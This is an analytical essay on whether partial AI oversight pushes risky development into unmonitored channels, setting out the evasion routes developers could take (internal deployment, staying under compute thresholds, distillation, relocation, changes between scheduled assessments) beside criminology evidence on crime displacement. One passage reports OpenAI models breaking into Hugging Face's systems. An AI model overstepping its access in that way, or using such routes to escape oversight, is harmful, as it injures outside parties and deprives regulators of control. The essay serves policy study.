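# Does partial oversight of AI displace risky development into unmonitored channels?

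## Partial oversight, displacement and diffusion of benefits

Oversight of artificial intelligence is partial when a rule covers only some ways of developing or using it. Most AI rules are partial because they apply only to models that a company releases to the public, to customers in one country, or to models above a certain size. Displacement occurs when people respond to such a rule by continuing the restricted activity in a form the rule does not cover. The concept comes from criminology, where researchers have debated since the 1970s whether a lock or a police patrol prevents a burglary or just moves it to another house.

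Suppose a law requires safety tests before a company may release a new AI model. A company builds a model but never releases it, so no tests take place. Its engineers use the model every day to write code and help design its successor. The public avoids any risk from a release, but nobody outside the company is monitoring the model. Has the law reduced dangerous work, moved it, or done neither?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill of September 2025, would leave a gap for AI systems that developers keep internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, but defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Developers would arguably have to give the government their code and training data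 on request even if they released nothing. But the government would enforce that duty through the ban on deployment, which doesn't apply to a system that stays in the developer's custody.

### Models, channels and rules

A model here is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier model" to mean one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. They largely determine how it responds, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

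Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and give customers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer can't log requests or cut off access.

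Internal deployment means using a working model only inside the organisation that built it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development because the system is already doing useful work for a restricted set of users. Those users often get a less restricted system than the public would. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let an internal system read private code or launch training runs. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A second developer can use it to transfer some of a restricted model's ability to a model that the restriction does not cover.

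There are three kinds of rules at issue. An evaluation mandate requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act requires this for the most capable general-purpose models, and signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit to assessing risk throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. A deployment rule sets conditions for making a model available to others. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a transparency report before a developer gives third parties access to a new frontier model. Senate negotiators have since worked on a stronger draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

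An API restriction limits who may use a model through its developer's servers, or for what purposes. The most drastic restriction is a shutdown. Two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model were shut down in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The White House guidelines are a good example of partial oversight. The White House asks makers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities to submit them for government testing before release, but the testing is voluntary, and American open-weight models are exempt whatever their abilities.

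### Six ways for an activity to move

Police researchers define displacement narrowly, as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another "as a result of some crime prevention initiative" (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Defining Displacement*). Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, credit the criminologist Thomas Reppetto with first describing these five forms in 1976. Many lists now add a sixth, a change of offender. CREST Research, a British centre that studies security threats, gives the example of Rotterdam's port, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after security improved.

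| What changes | In crime | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A thief moves to a street without cameras | A company runs a model internally instead of releasing it, or trains it in a country without the rule |
| Time | A burglar waits until the patrol has gone | A developer makes risky changes to a model between two scheduled assessments |
| Target | A robber turns from banks to petrol stations | A user who loses access to one model takes the same request to a rival or open-weight model |
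| Method | A burglar forces the window because the door has a new lock | A developer stays just under a legal threshold for computing power, or distils a stronger model |
| Offence | A burglar takes up cheque fraud | A user who cannot get help with malware asks for help with deceptive emails |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | A developer outside the rule supplies what a regulated developer withholds |

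Other papers discuss several of the AI entries. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might get around the EU AI Act, discusses developers who would move themselves or their systems abroad, and cites earlier work that treats computing thresholds as open to gaming. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) adds that firms may split a high-risk system into modules, rebrand it, or push the risk onto downstream users. The entry for time follows an example in Kwon and Casper in which a company assesses a system in January, retrains it and gives it new tools daily through February, judges each change too small to report, and by March is running a substantially different system.

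The sixth row is contentious. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls it replacement and reserves "displacement" for changes that the same offenders make to keep offending. The broader definition seems better for AI. If one company withholds a dangerous capability and another responds by supplying it to the same customers, a regulator who cares about the total amount of dangerous work has gained little.

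The analogy with crime is also weaker throughout the right-hand column because most of the AI moves are lawful, at least in the place where they end up. A burglary displaced to the next street is still a crime, and the police there will record it, but counting offences is not enough to find AI displacement.

Displacement also does not have to cancel out a rule's benefit. In the policing guide's example, crimes fall by 100 in one area and rise by 50 in a neighbouring area, a net reduction of 50. The guide calls displacement "benign" when the result is less harmful than what came before and "malign" when it is worse. Which of these has occurred depends on severity as well as volume. A model with its safeguards off and access to a company's servers may do more damage per use than the public version, so a fairly small shift from public to internal use could be malign.

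### Diffusion of benefits

The benefits of a restriction can also spread beyond the places, people, crimes or periods it targets, which is the opposite of displacement. Clarke and Weisburd proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for this effect. Researchers had already noticed it, usually while looking for something else, and had given it half a dozen names, including "halo effect" and "free rider effect".

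Clarke and Weisburd identified two processes behind diffusion of benefits. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far the risk of getting caught extends. When a bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 buses and dummies on three more, vandalism fell across the whole fleet, apparently because the children who did the damage could not tell which buses had cameras. In discouragement, offenders conclude that the crime in general is no longer worth the effort, even if the risk of arrest has not changed.

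In AI, deterrence would mean that a developer unsure whether a testing law covers its internal models tests them as a precaution. A company might also build a testing team for its public releases and then have it test every model, more out of habit than fear. The same rule can lead to extra testing by some developers and displacement by others, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

### A gap, growth and a cause

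Writing on AI policy often conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that a rule leaves a channel uncovered, that activity in that channel has grown, and that the rule caused the growth. Only the third is a claim of displacement, and the first two can both be true without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff at the company that never released its model gave AI models 10,000 tasks a day before the law. If they still give them 10,000 afterwards, the law has a gap, perhaps a bad one, but it has displaced nothing. If the figure rises to 20,000, displacement depends on what the figure would have been without the law. Displacement is still zero if the company would have reached 20,000 anyway because the new model had become good enough to do its researchers' work. If the company would have reached only 15,000, and the rest comes from computing capacity that the cancelled release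 left idle, the law has displaced 5,000 tasks a day.

The growth in internal use could plausibly have happened anyway. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best systems to themselves for commercial reasons: AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, a company that automates their work can pull further ahead, and a company that releases less reveals less to its rivals. These incentives exist with or without a testing law, so internal use would be expected to rise either way, and a rise alone is weak evidence that the law displaced anything.

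Small models raise the same difficulty. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, listed small, hidden, decentralised and open-weight models among the developments that could escape oversight based on computing power. But Kembery also cited an estimate that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every 8.4 months. At that rate, capable models will routinely fall below any fixed threshold, including models whose developers never considered it.

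*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the most developed case that restrictions on access displace AI risk, but its evidence does not establish displacement. Gomes notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run such models on home computers. This shows that an unmonitored channel exists and has grown. But people also want to run models themselves for other reasons, such as cost and privacy, and Gomes does not compare this growth with what would have happened if closed models had been easier to access. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whose organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools against the rules. Such disobedience may well be common, but the survey does not show whether bans increased the use of any AI tools.

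Gomes's best evidence on causation concerns chips. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. It is hard to doubt that the controls caused the smuggling, since the smugglers would have had no reason to falsify shipping papers if the chips could be exported freely. But the controls govern hardware, and the evidence does not carry over to a rule about who may use or release a model. The dollar figure also does not show how many purchases the controls prevented altogether.

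Paz goes further than Gomes, asserting that regulation "often displaces rather than eliminates harm" and that this is predictable in complex systems. The mechanisms are plausible, but Paz does not measure any of them, and arguing that firms have an incentive to move does not show how many do.

An apparent absence of displacement also deserves scepticism. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease on a case in which some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing. The increase in each crime would be lost in its normal variation, so even total displacement would go undetected. Internal AI use is even harder to observe because, as Kwon and Casper stress, it generates no user reports or press coverage, and outsiders learn mostly what the company chooses to disclose. A regulator who sees no growth in internal use may just be unable to observe it. Criminologists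 have better data but still struggle to establish causation. CREST Research warns that many studies in its review have designs that make it difficult to attribute displacement or diffusion to the intervention.

### Where restricted AI work could go

The most immediate place for displaced development to go is inside the company. Andrš (2026) recounts in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI later reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Internal use can therefore harm outsiders, although the incident is no evidence that a rule had led OpenAI to keep that model in-house. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such models. The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, reads the Act as generally excluding purely internal use,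 with exceptions, while Kwon and Casper think it covers most models in operational use.

Users who lose access to a closed model can turn to open-weight ones. How much they give up by switching depends on how far behind those models are, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year.

The remaining destination is another country, where developers can relocate and users can find suppliers. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of choosing a location for its lighter rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this warning as part of a case against safety rules, and rejects that case. OpenAI has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but that doesn't make its warning wrong. The warning is a causal claim, so supporting it would require finding developers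 who left but would have stayed without the rule.

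## What crime research found about displacement

Critics of crime prevention predicted displacement decades before OpenAI did. Criminologists have since looked for it in more than a hundred evaluations. Most found partial displacement or none, and diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls in nearby areas that weren't targeted, was about as common as displacement. The main exception is an experiment on 1,919 streets in Bogotá, Colombia, where property crime appears to have risen near the streets that received extra attention.

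### Counting cases

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, gates, lighting and cameras that make a crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. They found displacement in 26% of the tests for it, and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not mean that 26% of the prevented crime moved elsewhere. A test in which ten burglaries moved counts the same as one in which a thousand did. One evaluation could also contribute several tests, such as one for displacement to other streets and another for displacement to other hours of the day.

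To measure how much crime moved, reviewers have to compare the change in crime nearby with the change in the treated area. Guerette and Bowers had enough data to do this for only 13 studies. They used the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the two changes after allowing for the trend in a control area. Where displacement occurred in these studies, it was partial, so the measures still prevented more crime than they moved. Diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement. This is much better evidence than the percentages, but it comes from about an eighth of the evaluations, and the ones that published full figures may not be typical.

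Older reviews had found similar results. In 1993, John Eck found signs of substantial displacement in only 9% of 33 studies, and a year later René Hesseling found no displacement in 40% of the cases he reviewed. Neither searched the literature systematically, and both mostly counted the studies that did and didn't find displacement, without weighing the size of the effects.

The newest general review, by CREST Research, covered studies published up to March 2021 and found some displacement in 38 of the 69 that looked for it, or 55%. That is about twice the 2009 figure, but the 2009 figure is a share of tests, while this one is a share of studies. If every test had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, a study with three tests would show it at least once about 60% of the time. The two figures are therefore compatible, and displacement may not have become more common.

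CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tested for it and concluded that diffusion is the more likely outcome. The counts only weakly support that conclusion, because fewer than half as many studies tested for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers may be more likely to test for diffusion when they already see signs of it in their data.

### Crime around policed areas

Reviews of policing have measured the size of the effects more often. They usually put each study on a common scale by calculating an odds ratio, which takes only four counts of crime:

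odds ratio = (crimes before ÷ crimes after, in the area of interest) ÷ (crimes before ÷ crimes after, in a comparison area)

The reviewer calculates this ratio once for the area the police targeted and again for the surrounding streets. If the surrounding streets go from 100 crimes to 80 while the comparison area stays at 100, the ratio for those streets is 1.25. A ratio above 1 there suggests diffusion, and a ratio below 1 suggests displacement. The usual standard error is valid only if crimes occur independently. They often don't, so many reviewers double the standard error as a rough correction.

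Kate Bowers and colleagues applied this method in 2011 to 16 evaluations of geographically focused policing, such as extra patrols and crackdowns. Crime fell on average in the targeted areas, and in the surrounding areas diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. Diffusion was most likely in the studies with the strongest designs, including randomised trials. This counts against the suspicion that earlier studies missed displacement because their designs were weak, since stronger designs should then have detected more of it. In 2012, Anthony Braga and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits across 13 studies of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on small places with a lot of crime.

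Findings from small targets might not apply to larger areas, because an offender who avoids one corner may avoid the next corner too. Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, therefore reviewed measures covering areas larger than a hot spot. They found 43 eligible studies, none with random assignment, and could pool the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, and they found no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

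An average near zero could mean that little happened nearby in any of the 20 studies, or that displacement in some of them offset diffusion in others. An evidence map from 3ie, an organisation that assesses evaluations of development programmes, also gives the review by Telep and colleagues a "Low" confidence level, which is a reason to put less weight on it than on the reviews of smaller areas. There is still little evidence on large areas. For *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024) searched for studies of extra patrols in police beats, precincts or whole jurisdictions and found 17.

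### The Jersey City study

In most evaluations, displacement is an afterthought, and the sites and data suit a different question. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, summarise what they believe was the first study with displacement as its main outcome. The full article, *Does crime just move around the corner?*, appeared in 2006.

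The researchers worked with the police in Jersey City, New Jersey, and chose sites where any displacement ought to show. They wanted small areas with no physical barrier around them, next to streets with enough crime for a fall to be visible but not so much that newcomers would go unnoticed. They also preferred crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed the offenders would have to keep earning. One site was a drug market on Storms Avenue and the other was a centre of street prostitution on Cornelison Avenue. They dropped a third site, for burglary, because the police there did not follow the plan consistently.

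The police response was intense. Nine narcotics officers worked the Storms Avenue site, which previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. At Cornelison Avenue, two officers patrolled full-time, and undercover policewomen arrested large numbers of clients in seven operations. The police also had a fence built around a troublesome patch of woodland and worked with community groups that offered the women drug treatment and other help.

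The researchers drew two rings of streets around each site. These streets received no extra policing, and project officers had to justify any arrest they made there. Trained observers watched single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, before, during and after the operation, and made just over 3,000 observations at each site.

Observed prostitution on Cornelison Avenue fell by almost 70% in the first month. Adjusted for the citywide trend, it also fell by 63% in the inner ring and 55% in the outer one. Observed drug activity on Storms Avenue fell by 55% in the first month, and the adjusted declines in its two rings ranged from 33% to 80% across periods. Drug activity in the rings started low, so those declines weren't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Declines in general disorder, such as public drinking and loud disputes, were significant in the target area and in both rings.

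The study covered only two sites and had no comparison sites, so the researchers had to allow for wider trends using emergency calls from the whole city. It also had only one round of observations before the police moved in, so an unusually busy month at that point would have exaggerated every later decline. Even so, a large influx of offenders would have stayed hidden only if both rings at both sites had departed from their own trends.

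The researchers also interviewed 98 people who had been arrested at the two sites to learn why offenders had stayed put. Only three of the prostitutes (9.7%) and six of the drug arrestees (11.8%) reported moving. Most lived near where they worked and felt safer where they knew people. One prostitute said that in a familiar area she could find someone to help her if she got into trouble. Other dealers kept drug dealers from moving. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said, adding that people who tried it got killed.

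These interviews probably understate movement, because a dealer who had moved across town was less likely to be arrested at the old site. But the reasons given are specific and believable, and they fit other research. In a 1984 British study, Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars what they did when something prevented a planned burglary. Only 43% said they would look for another target. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, prostitutes told Roger Matthews that they had stopped working because the nearest other area was too far away to be worth the effort.

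The Jersey City interviews also help explain why crime fell in streets that got no extra policing. Some of the people who had offended there were in jail. Others didn't know where the operation ended or how long it would last, and guessed it covered a larger area than it did.

### The Bogotá experiment

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports the most serious evidence on the other side. In 2016 a new mayor of Bogotá wanted to concentrate police and city services on high-crime streets, and the city agreed to choose the streets by lottery. The sample was 1,919 street segments, each a stretch of road between two intersections. They were just over 1% of the city's segments but had 21% of its reported crime.

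The lottery gave extra patrols to 756 street segments and extra municipal services, mainly clean-ups and street light repairs, to 201. These totals include 75 segments that got both. The other 1,037 got neither. For eight months, the police spent 92 minutes a day on each control segment and about 77 minutes more on each segment chosen for patrols. The police had crime data for every segment in Bogotá, so the researchers could also track crime on tens of thousands of segments within 250 metres of a treated one.

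Reported crime fell by an estimated 13% on streets with extra patrols and 18% on streets with extra municipal services, though neither result was statistically significant. Together, these reductions amount to about 101 crimes prevented. Reported crime rose on nearby streets. The estimated increase was only about 0.017 crimes per street near extra patrols, but there were 52,095 such streets. Adding a small increase near streets with extra services brings the estimated total to 914 crimes.

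The table gives the net effect on treated and nearby streets together.

| Reported crime | Estimated net change over eight months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −176 to +56 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment did not establish that overall crime, or even property crime, rose. It does make a large benefit unlikely. Blattman and colleagues calculate that the results rule out a fall of more than 2–3% in the city's reported crime. Even a fall of that size would be small, given that patrol time almost doubled on hundreds of streets.

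The contrast between property and violent crime has somewhat better support than either estimate alone. The two net changes differed by 1,167 crimes (p = 0.071), so chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time if both kinds of crime had responded alike. The p-value drops to 0.017 when the analysis allows for the possibility that patrols and services reinforce each other, but that result depends on the 75 streets that received both, which happened to have more crime beforehand.

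Blattman and colleagues explain the contrast by motive. A thief's motive is sustained. Someone who wants to steal a phone and sell it still wants to after noticing a patrol, and can do it a few streets away, so police presence in one place mostly changes where the theft happens. Crimes of passion may never happen if the moment passes, since two drunk men about to fight may have no reason to an hour later. This fits the mayor's office's estimate that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 came out of fights, while 12% were contract killings and 5% were violent robberies.

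This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers interviewed police officers and residents, not offenders, and they inferred motive from the category of crime, even though some robberies are impulsive and some assaults are planned.

The size of the estimates is also odd. They imply nine additional crimes nearby for every crime prevented on a treated street. For property crime and patrols alone, the ratio is even higher, with roughly 25 crimes prevented and nearly 800 added. Offenders who only changed streets could not commit that many extra crimes unless the new streets were so much less lucrative that they had to steal many times as often. More likely, the true effect on treated streets was larger than estimated, or the true effect on nearby streets was smaller. The direction of the property-crime result is worth taking seriously, but the figure of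 990 does not measure how much crime moved.

The direction of the estimated effect also depends somewhat on the method. In their main analysis, Blattman and colleagues assumed that every street within 250 metres of a treated one was equally exposed. They again found increases when they assumed that exposure faded with distance, but these were further from statistical significance. When they counted the treated streets near each street, the estimated effect of patrols on neighbouring streets was slightly negative, with a p-value above 0.95.

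Blattman and colleagues therefore conclude in the 2019 paper that there is little evidence of spillovers in either direction overall, with some signs of displacement for property crime. Their abstract for another version of the working paper, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, makes a firmer claim of displacement, that in most cases crime "appears to displace to neighboring streets". The more cautious wording is closer to the numbers. *Micro Places*, part of the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's database of police research, classifies the version published in a journal in 2021 as "Very Rigorous" and its results as "Mixed effects".

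### Why the results differ

Motive alone cannot explain why the Bogotá and Jersey City results differ. Drug dealers and prostitutes work for money, and the Jersey City researchers picked those offences because the motive would persist. Most of the offenders still stayed put, because they relied on regular clients and people who would help them where they were, and rivals would attack them elsewhere. A pickpocket or a car thief can work on any busy street. So a sustained motive probably makes displacement possible without making it likely, and whether it happens depends largely on how much offenders would lose by moving. The Jersey City study could not show whether thieves behave differently because its burglary site dropped out.

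Other studies support the idea that motive matters when moving is easy. Blattman and colleagues cite work by Melissa Dell, who found that drug trafficking in Mexico shifted to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased. In an experiment in India, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. Trafficking organisations have the money and people to open new routes, and a driver already on the way home can easily change course.

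The police also did different things in the two cities. In Jersey City they jailed people, and a jailed dealer can't sell drugs on the next block. In Bogotá the extra patrols produced no detectable increase in arrests or in seizures of drugs and guns, so any effect had to come from scaring offenders off, which leaves them free to go elsewhere. On this reading, Bogotá is better evidence about visible patrols than about operations that remove offenders. The amount of policing may matter as well. Two studies of areas in London and Buenos Aires guarded by police around the clock found no displacement to other places, and in Bogotá the 75 streets that received both patrols and services had the largest estimated fall in crime, at 57%. But that last estimate is fragile, because it isn't statistically significant without an adjustment for the streets' earlier crime levels.

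Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. The typical hot spots experiment has fewer than 30 places in each group, too few to detect a small change in crime on surrounding streets. Blattman and colleagues designed their experiment to detect spillovers of about 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much crime normally varies from street to street). They estimate that it had about ten times the statistical power of earlier studies.

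Blattman and colleagues also doubt that the earlier results are as precise as they look. Of the 13 estimates of nearby effects in the review by Braga and colleagues, eight have p-values below 0.001. No estimate from Bogotá came close to that, even with 1,919 streets. Blattman and colleagues suspect that many of the small studies treated neighbouring places as independent when they weren't, which makes the margins of error too narrow. If so, the average in the review could still be right, but it is far less certain than it appears. Among the nine hot spots studies with more than 15 control places, six reported diffusion and three reported displacement.

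Displaced crime can also distort the comparison a study depends on. Suppose two streets have ten burglaries each, and when police patrol one, two of its burglaries move to the other. The patrolled street now has eight burglaries and the control street has twelve, so a researcher comparing them would credit the patrol with a difference of four, although it prevented nothing. Diffusion causes the opposite error, because crime also falls on the control street and the comparison understates the patrol's effect. These errors hardly matter in a small study with widely scattered sites, but they were a greater concern in Bogotá, where hundreds of control streets lay close to treated ones.

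Blattman and colleagues sorted the control streets into three bands: within 250 metres of a treated street, from 250 to 500 metres away, and further out. Crime in the two outer bands did not differ significantly, so they merged those bands and used them as the control group. But streets in the dense city centre lie near a treated street in almost any lottery, while streets on the outskirts rarely do, so a simple comparison of near and far streets is partly a comparison of the centre with the suburbs. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each street by how likely it had been to land in its group. They then reran the lottery thousands of times on a computer to see how large a difference chance alone would create. Without these corrections, the apparent displacement would have been much larger and highly significant, so a study that omits them can show displacement that didn't happen.

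Given this uncertainty, the two bodies of evidence conflict less than their main findings suggest. In the review by Braga and colleagues, the average effect on nearby crime was a fall of 0.104 standard deviations. For extra patrols in Bogotá, measured on an index that combined reported crime with residents' accounts, the 90% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.110 to a rise of 0.124, which just includes the review's average. A reasonable reading is that full displacement is unusual, diffusion is common but less certain than the reviews imply, and theft is more likely to move than violence.

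### Moves that most studies would miss

Nearly all of this evidence concerns crime that moves a short distance. Hot spots studies typically monitor one or two blocks around the target, or about 100 to 150 metres. A wider ring would include crimes by offenders who travel further, but it would also include so many ordinary crimes that a few dozen displaced burglaries would go undetected. Even in Bogotá, the researchers could not have detected a thief who moved to a rich district across the city. They acknowledge that some crime undoubtedly moves in this way, and they cite a study of police operations in Rio de Janeiro's favelas that found effects in places that weren't nearby. The traffickers in Mexico moved between municipalities, so a two-block ring would have missed them.

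Researchers have looked far less often for changes in timing, target or method than for movement to other places. In the evaluations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed, only 5% of the tests were for a shift to other times, but 36% of those detected one. Another 14% were for a shift to other targets, and 33% of those detected one. Of the tests for movement to other places, 23% detected it. The less-studied forms may be more common, or researchers may test for them mainly when they already have reason to suspect them.

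Individual cases show that such shifts can accompany a real reduction in crime. After one English scheme gated the alleys behind houses, burglary fell substantially overall, although after a delay burglars began to break in through the front more often. A study with a short follow-up would have found the fall but missed the change of method. CREST describes a scheme in which residents marked their belongings so that stolen goods could be traced. Burglary of homes fell, while burglary of businesses rose. Vehicle theft, bicycle theft and robbery rose after another scheme installed devices to prevent burglary.

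Because these crimes differ in seriousness, some economists estimate each one's cost to society and compare the totals, although the cost of fear or distress is hard to measure.

Cases where one offender replaces another are even harder to detect, because crime figures may show only that an arrest had no effect. CREST found only one study that reported a change of offender, the one on Rotterdam's port.

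Any of these shifts can also take an offence out of the data. A survey in Bogotá suggested that official statistics captured only about a fifth of all crime there, so a switch to offences that victims seldom report would have looked like a decline. In Jersey City, researchers measured prostitution by what observers could see from the street. Some of the women on Cornelison Avenue responded to the police by arranging to meet clients in advance, which kept them off the street. To the observers, this would have looked like less prostitution, and the researchers learned about the meetings only through interviews and fieldwork. Weisburd and colleagues argue that the total amount of prostitution probably still fell, and that moving it indoors was itself a gain for the neighbourhood. Both may be true, but the street observations could not show how much of the 70% decline was prostitution that had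 stopped and how much had moved out of sight.

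## When a restricted activity moves and when it stops

A drug dealer whose corner fills with police can keep selling there and risk arrest, sell somewhere else, or stop selling. An AI company facing a new testing law has much the same options. It can release its model and pay for the tests, use the model in a way the law doesn't cover, or abandon it.

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, applied rational choice theory to whether an offender who can't commit one crime will commit another. They treated crime as something offenders choose, so an offender may find that no alternative is worth the trouble. Theories that trace crime to a deep-seated disposition, by contrast, imply that the offender will commit another crime. Cornish and Clarke called the features that shape the choice "choice-structuring properties". For a theft, these include the skill and time it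 takes, the likely cash and the risk of punishment.

### Continue, move or stop

A simple model captures this reasoning. Let B be the value of the activity to the actor for as long as they expect to continue it. The rule reduces the value of continuing as before by R, through fees, delay or the risk of a penalty. An uncovered channel offers a fraction s of B. M is the loss from switching to it, and D is the extra expected penalty there (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss). Stopping frees time and money worth A.

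value of continuing = B − R

value of moving = sB − M − D

value of stopping = A

The actor moves only if moving is worth more than both continuing and stopping. Moving is worth more than continuing when R > (1 − s)B + M + D, and more than stopping when sB − M − D > A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100, A is 20, s is 0.8, M is 10 and D is 5. Moving is then worth 65. If the rule lowers the value of continuing by 30, continuing is worth 70 and the actor complies. If the reduction is 50, the actor moves. With a much worse substitute, where s is 0.3, moving is worth only 15, which is less than the 20 from stopping. The actor then complies until the reduction exceeds 80, and stops beyond that.

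A restricted activity is therefore more likely to move when the actor has a sustained motive and a close substitute, and when switching is easy and adds little risk of detection. A sustained motive matters because the actor has to switch only once but benefits for as long as the activity lasts. Blattman and colleagues gave a similar reason why theft in Bogotá seemed to move more readily than violence.

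The rule also has to be burdensome enough to make moving worthwhile. A light testing duty may displace almost nothing because complying is easier than finding a way around it. A well-enforced ban makes it pointless to continue where the ban applies, so developers will move if they prefer that to stopping.

Actors also need to know about the alternative. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new territory or learn new methods, so crime falls at least for a while. It adds that blocking a crime can make a lawful way of meeting the same need more attractive. In the model, this is a rise in A relative to the other options.

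### Motorcycles and car locks

A German helmet law shows how poor substitutes can limit displacement. West Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets from 1976, but motorcycle thefts fell only after the police began issuing on-the-spot fines in 1980, which meant that a thief without a helmet would attract attention. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) found that by 1986 the theft rate was less than 40% of its 1980 level, with about 100,000 fewer thefts a year.

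Mayhew and colleagues looked for displacement to cars and bicycles, the most plausible alternatives for someone who wanted a joyride or a way home. Annual car thefts rose by about 6,000, similar to the rise in the years before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose at first but ended more than 50,000 lower, although a change in insurance may have made owners less likely to report them. Even if the fines caused every additional car theft, those thefts would equal only about 6% of the drop in motorcycle thefts.

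Cars were harder to break into and drive, and robbing someone for the taxi fare would have required violence. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that displacement is most likely when another offence serves a similar purpose without much more risk or effort. They expected professional thieves to carry a helmet, so the fines probably stopped mainly casual thieves.

Steering locks are a closer parallel to partial oversight because two countries covered different shares of their cars. West Germany required locks on new cars and most new motorcycles from July 1961, and those already on the road had to have them by mid-1962. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960. British manufacturers agreed to fit locks only to new cars, starting in 1970. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that new cars' share of thefts in a British study fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1%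 in 1973, while older cars' risk of theft nearly doubled.

An older car without a lock was an excellent substitute, since a thief could find one on the same street and steal it with the same skills. But displacement can't explain why vehicle thefts in Britain rose by 42% over those four years, because a theft that moves from a new car to an old one leaves the total unchanged. Something else was increasing thefts, and it probably accounts for part of the extra risk to older cars.

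The supply of unprotected cars then shrank. Researchers expected the share of London's cars with locks to rise from 37% in 1973 to 81% by 1980. During the 1980s the rate of vehicle theft grew slowly, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. A growing share of stolen vehicles was never recovered, which Webb takes as a sign that the locks had stopped casual thieves more than professionals. An AI rule that covers closed models but exempts open-weight ones resembles the British scheme, except that the supply of exempt models is growing.

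### The leakage rate and the break-even point

The leakage rate, L, is how much uncovered activity a rule adds for each unit of covered activity it removes. If a rule removes 100 uses of a restricted model and adds 30 uses of an unrestricted one, L is 0.3. A negative L means uncovered activity fell too, which is diffusion of benefits.

Whether the rule reduces harm also depends on how harmful the uncovered activity is. Let h be the harm from one unit of covered activity, and let each uncovered unit be k times as harmful. If the rule removes C units, it prevents Ch of harm and adds LCkh:

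change in total harm = LCkh − Ch = Ch(Lk − 1)

Total harm therefore falls only when L × k is below 1.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule removes 100 units of activity, each causing one unit of harm, and L is 0.3. If k is 2, the 30 new units cause 60 units of harm, and total harm falls by 40. If k is 4, they cause 120, and total harm rises by 20 even though the rule stopped 70% of the activity. The break-even value of k is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

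The formula leaves out any reduction in harm from covered activity that continues. If another 900 units stay within the rule and testing makes each of them 5% less harmful, the rule prevents another 45 units of harm. Total harm then falls by 25 even when k is 4. This reduction could be the largest effect of a testing law, which is meant to make releases safer and may prevent very few of them.

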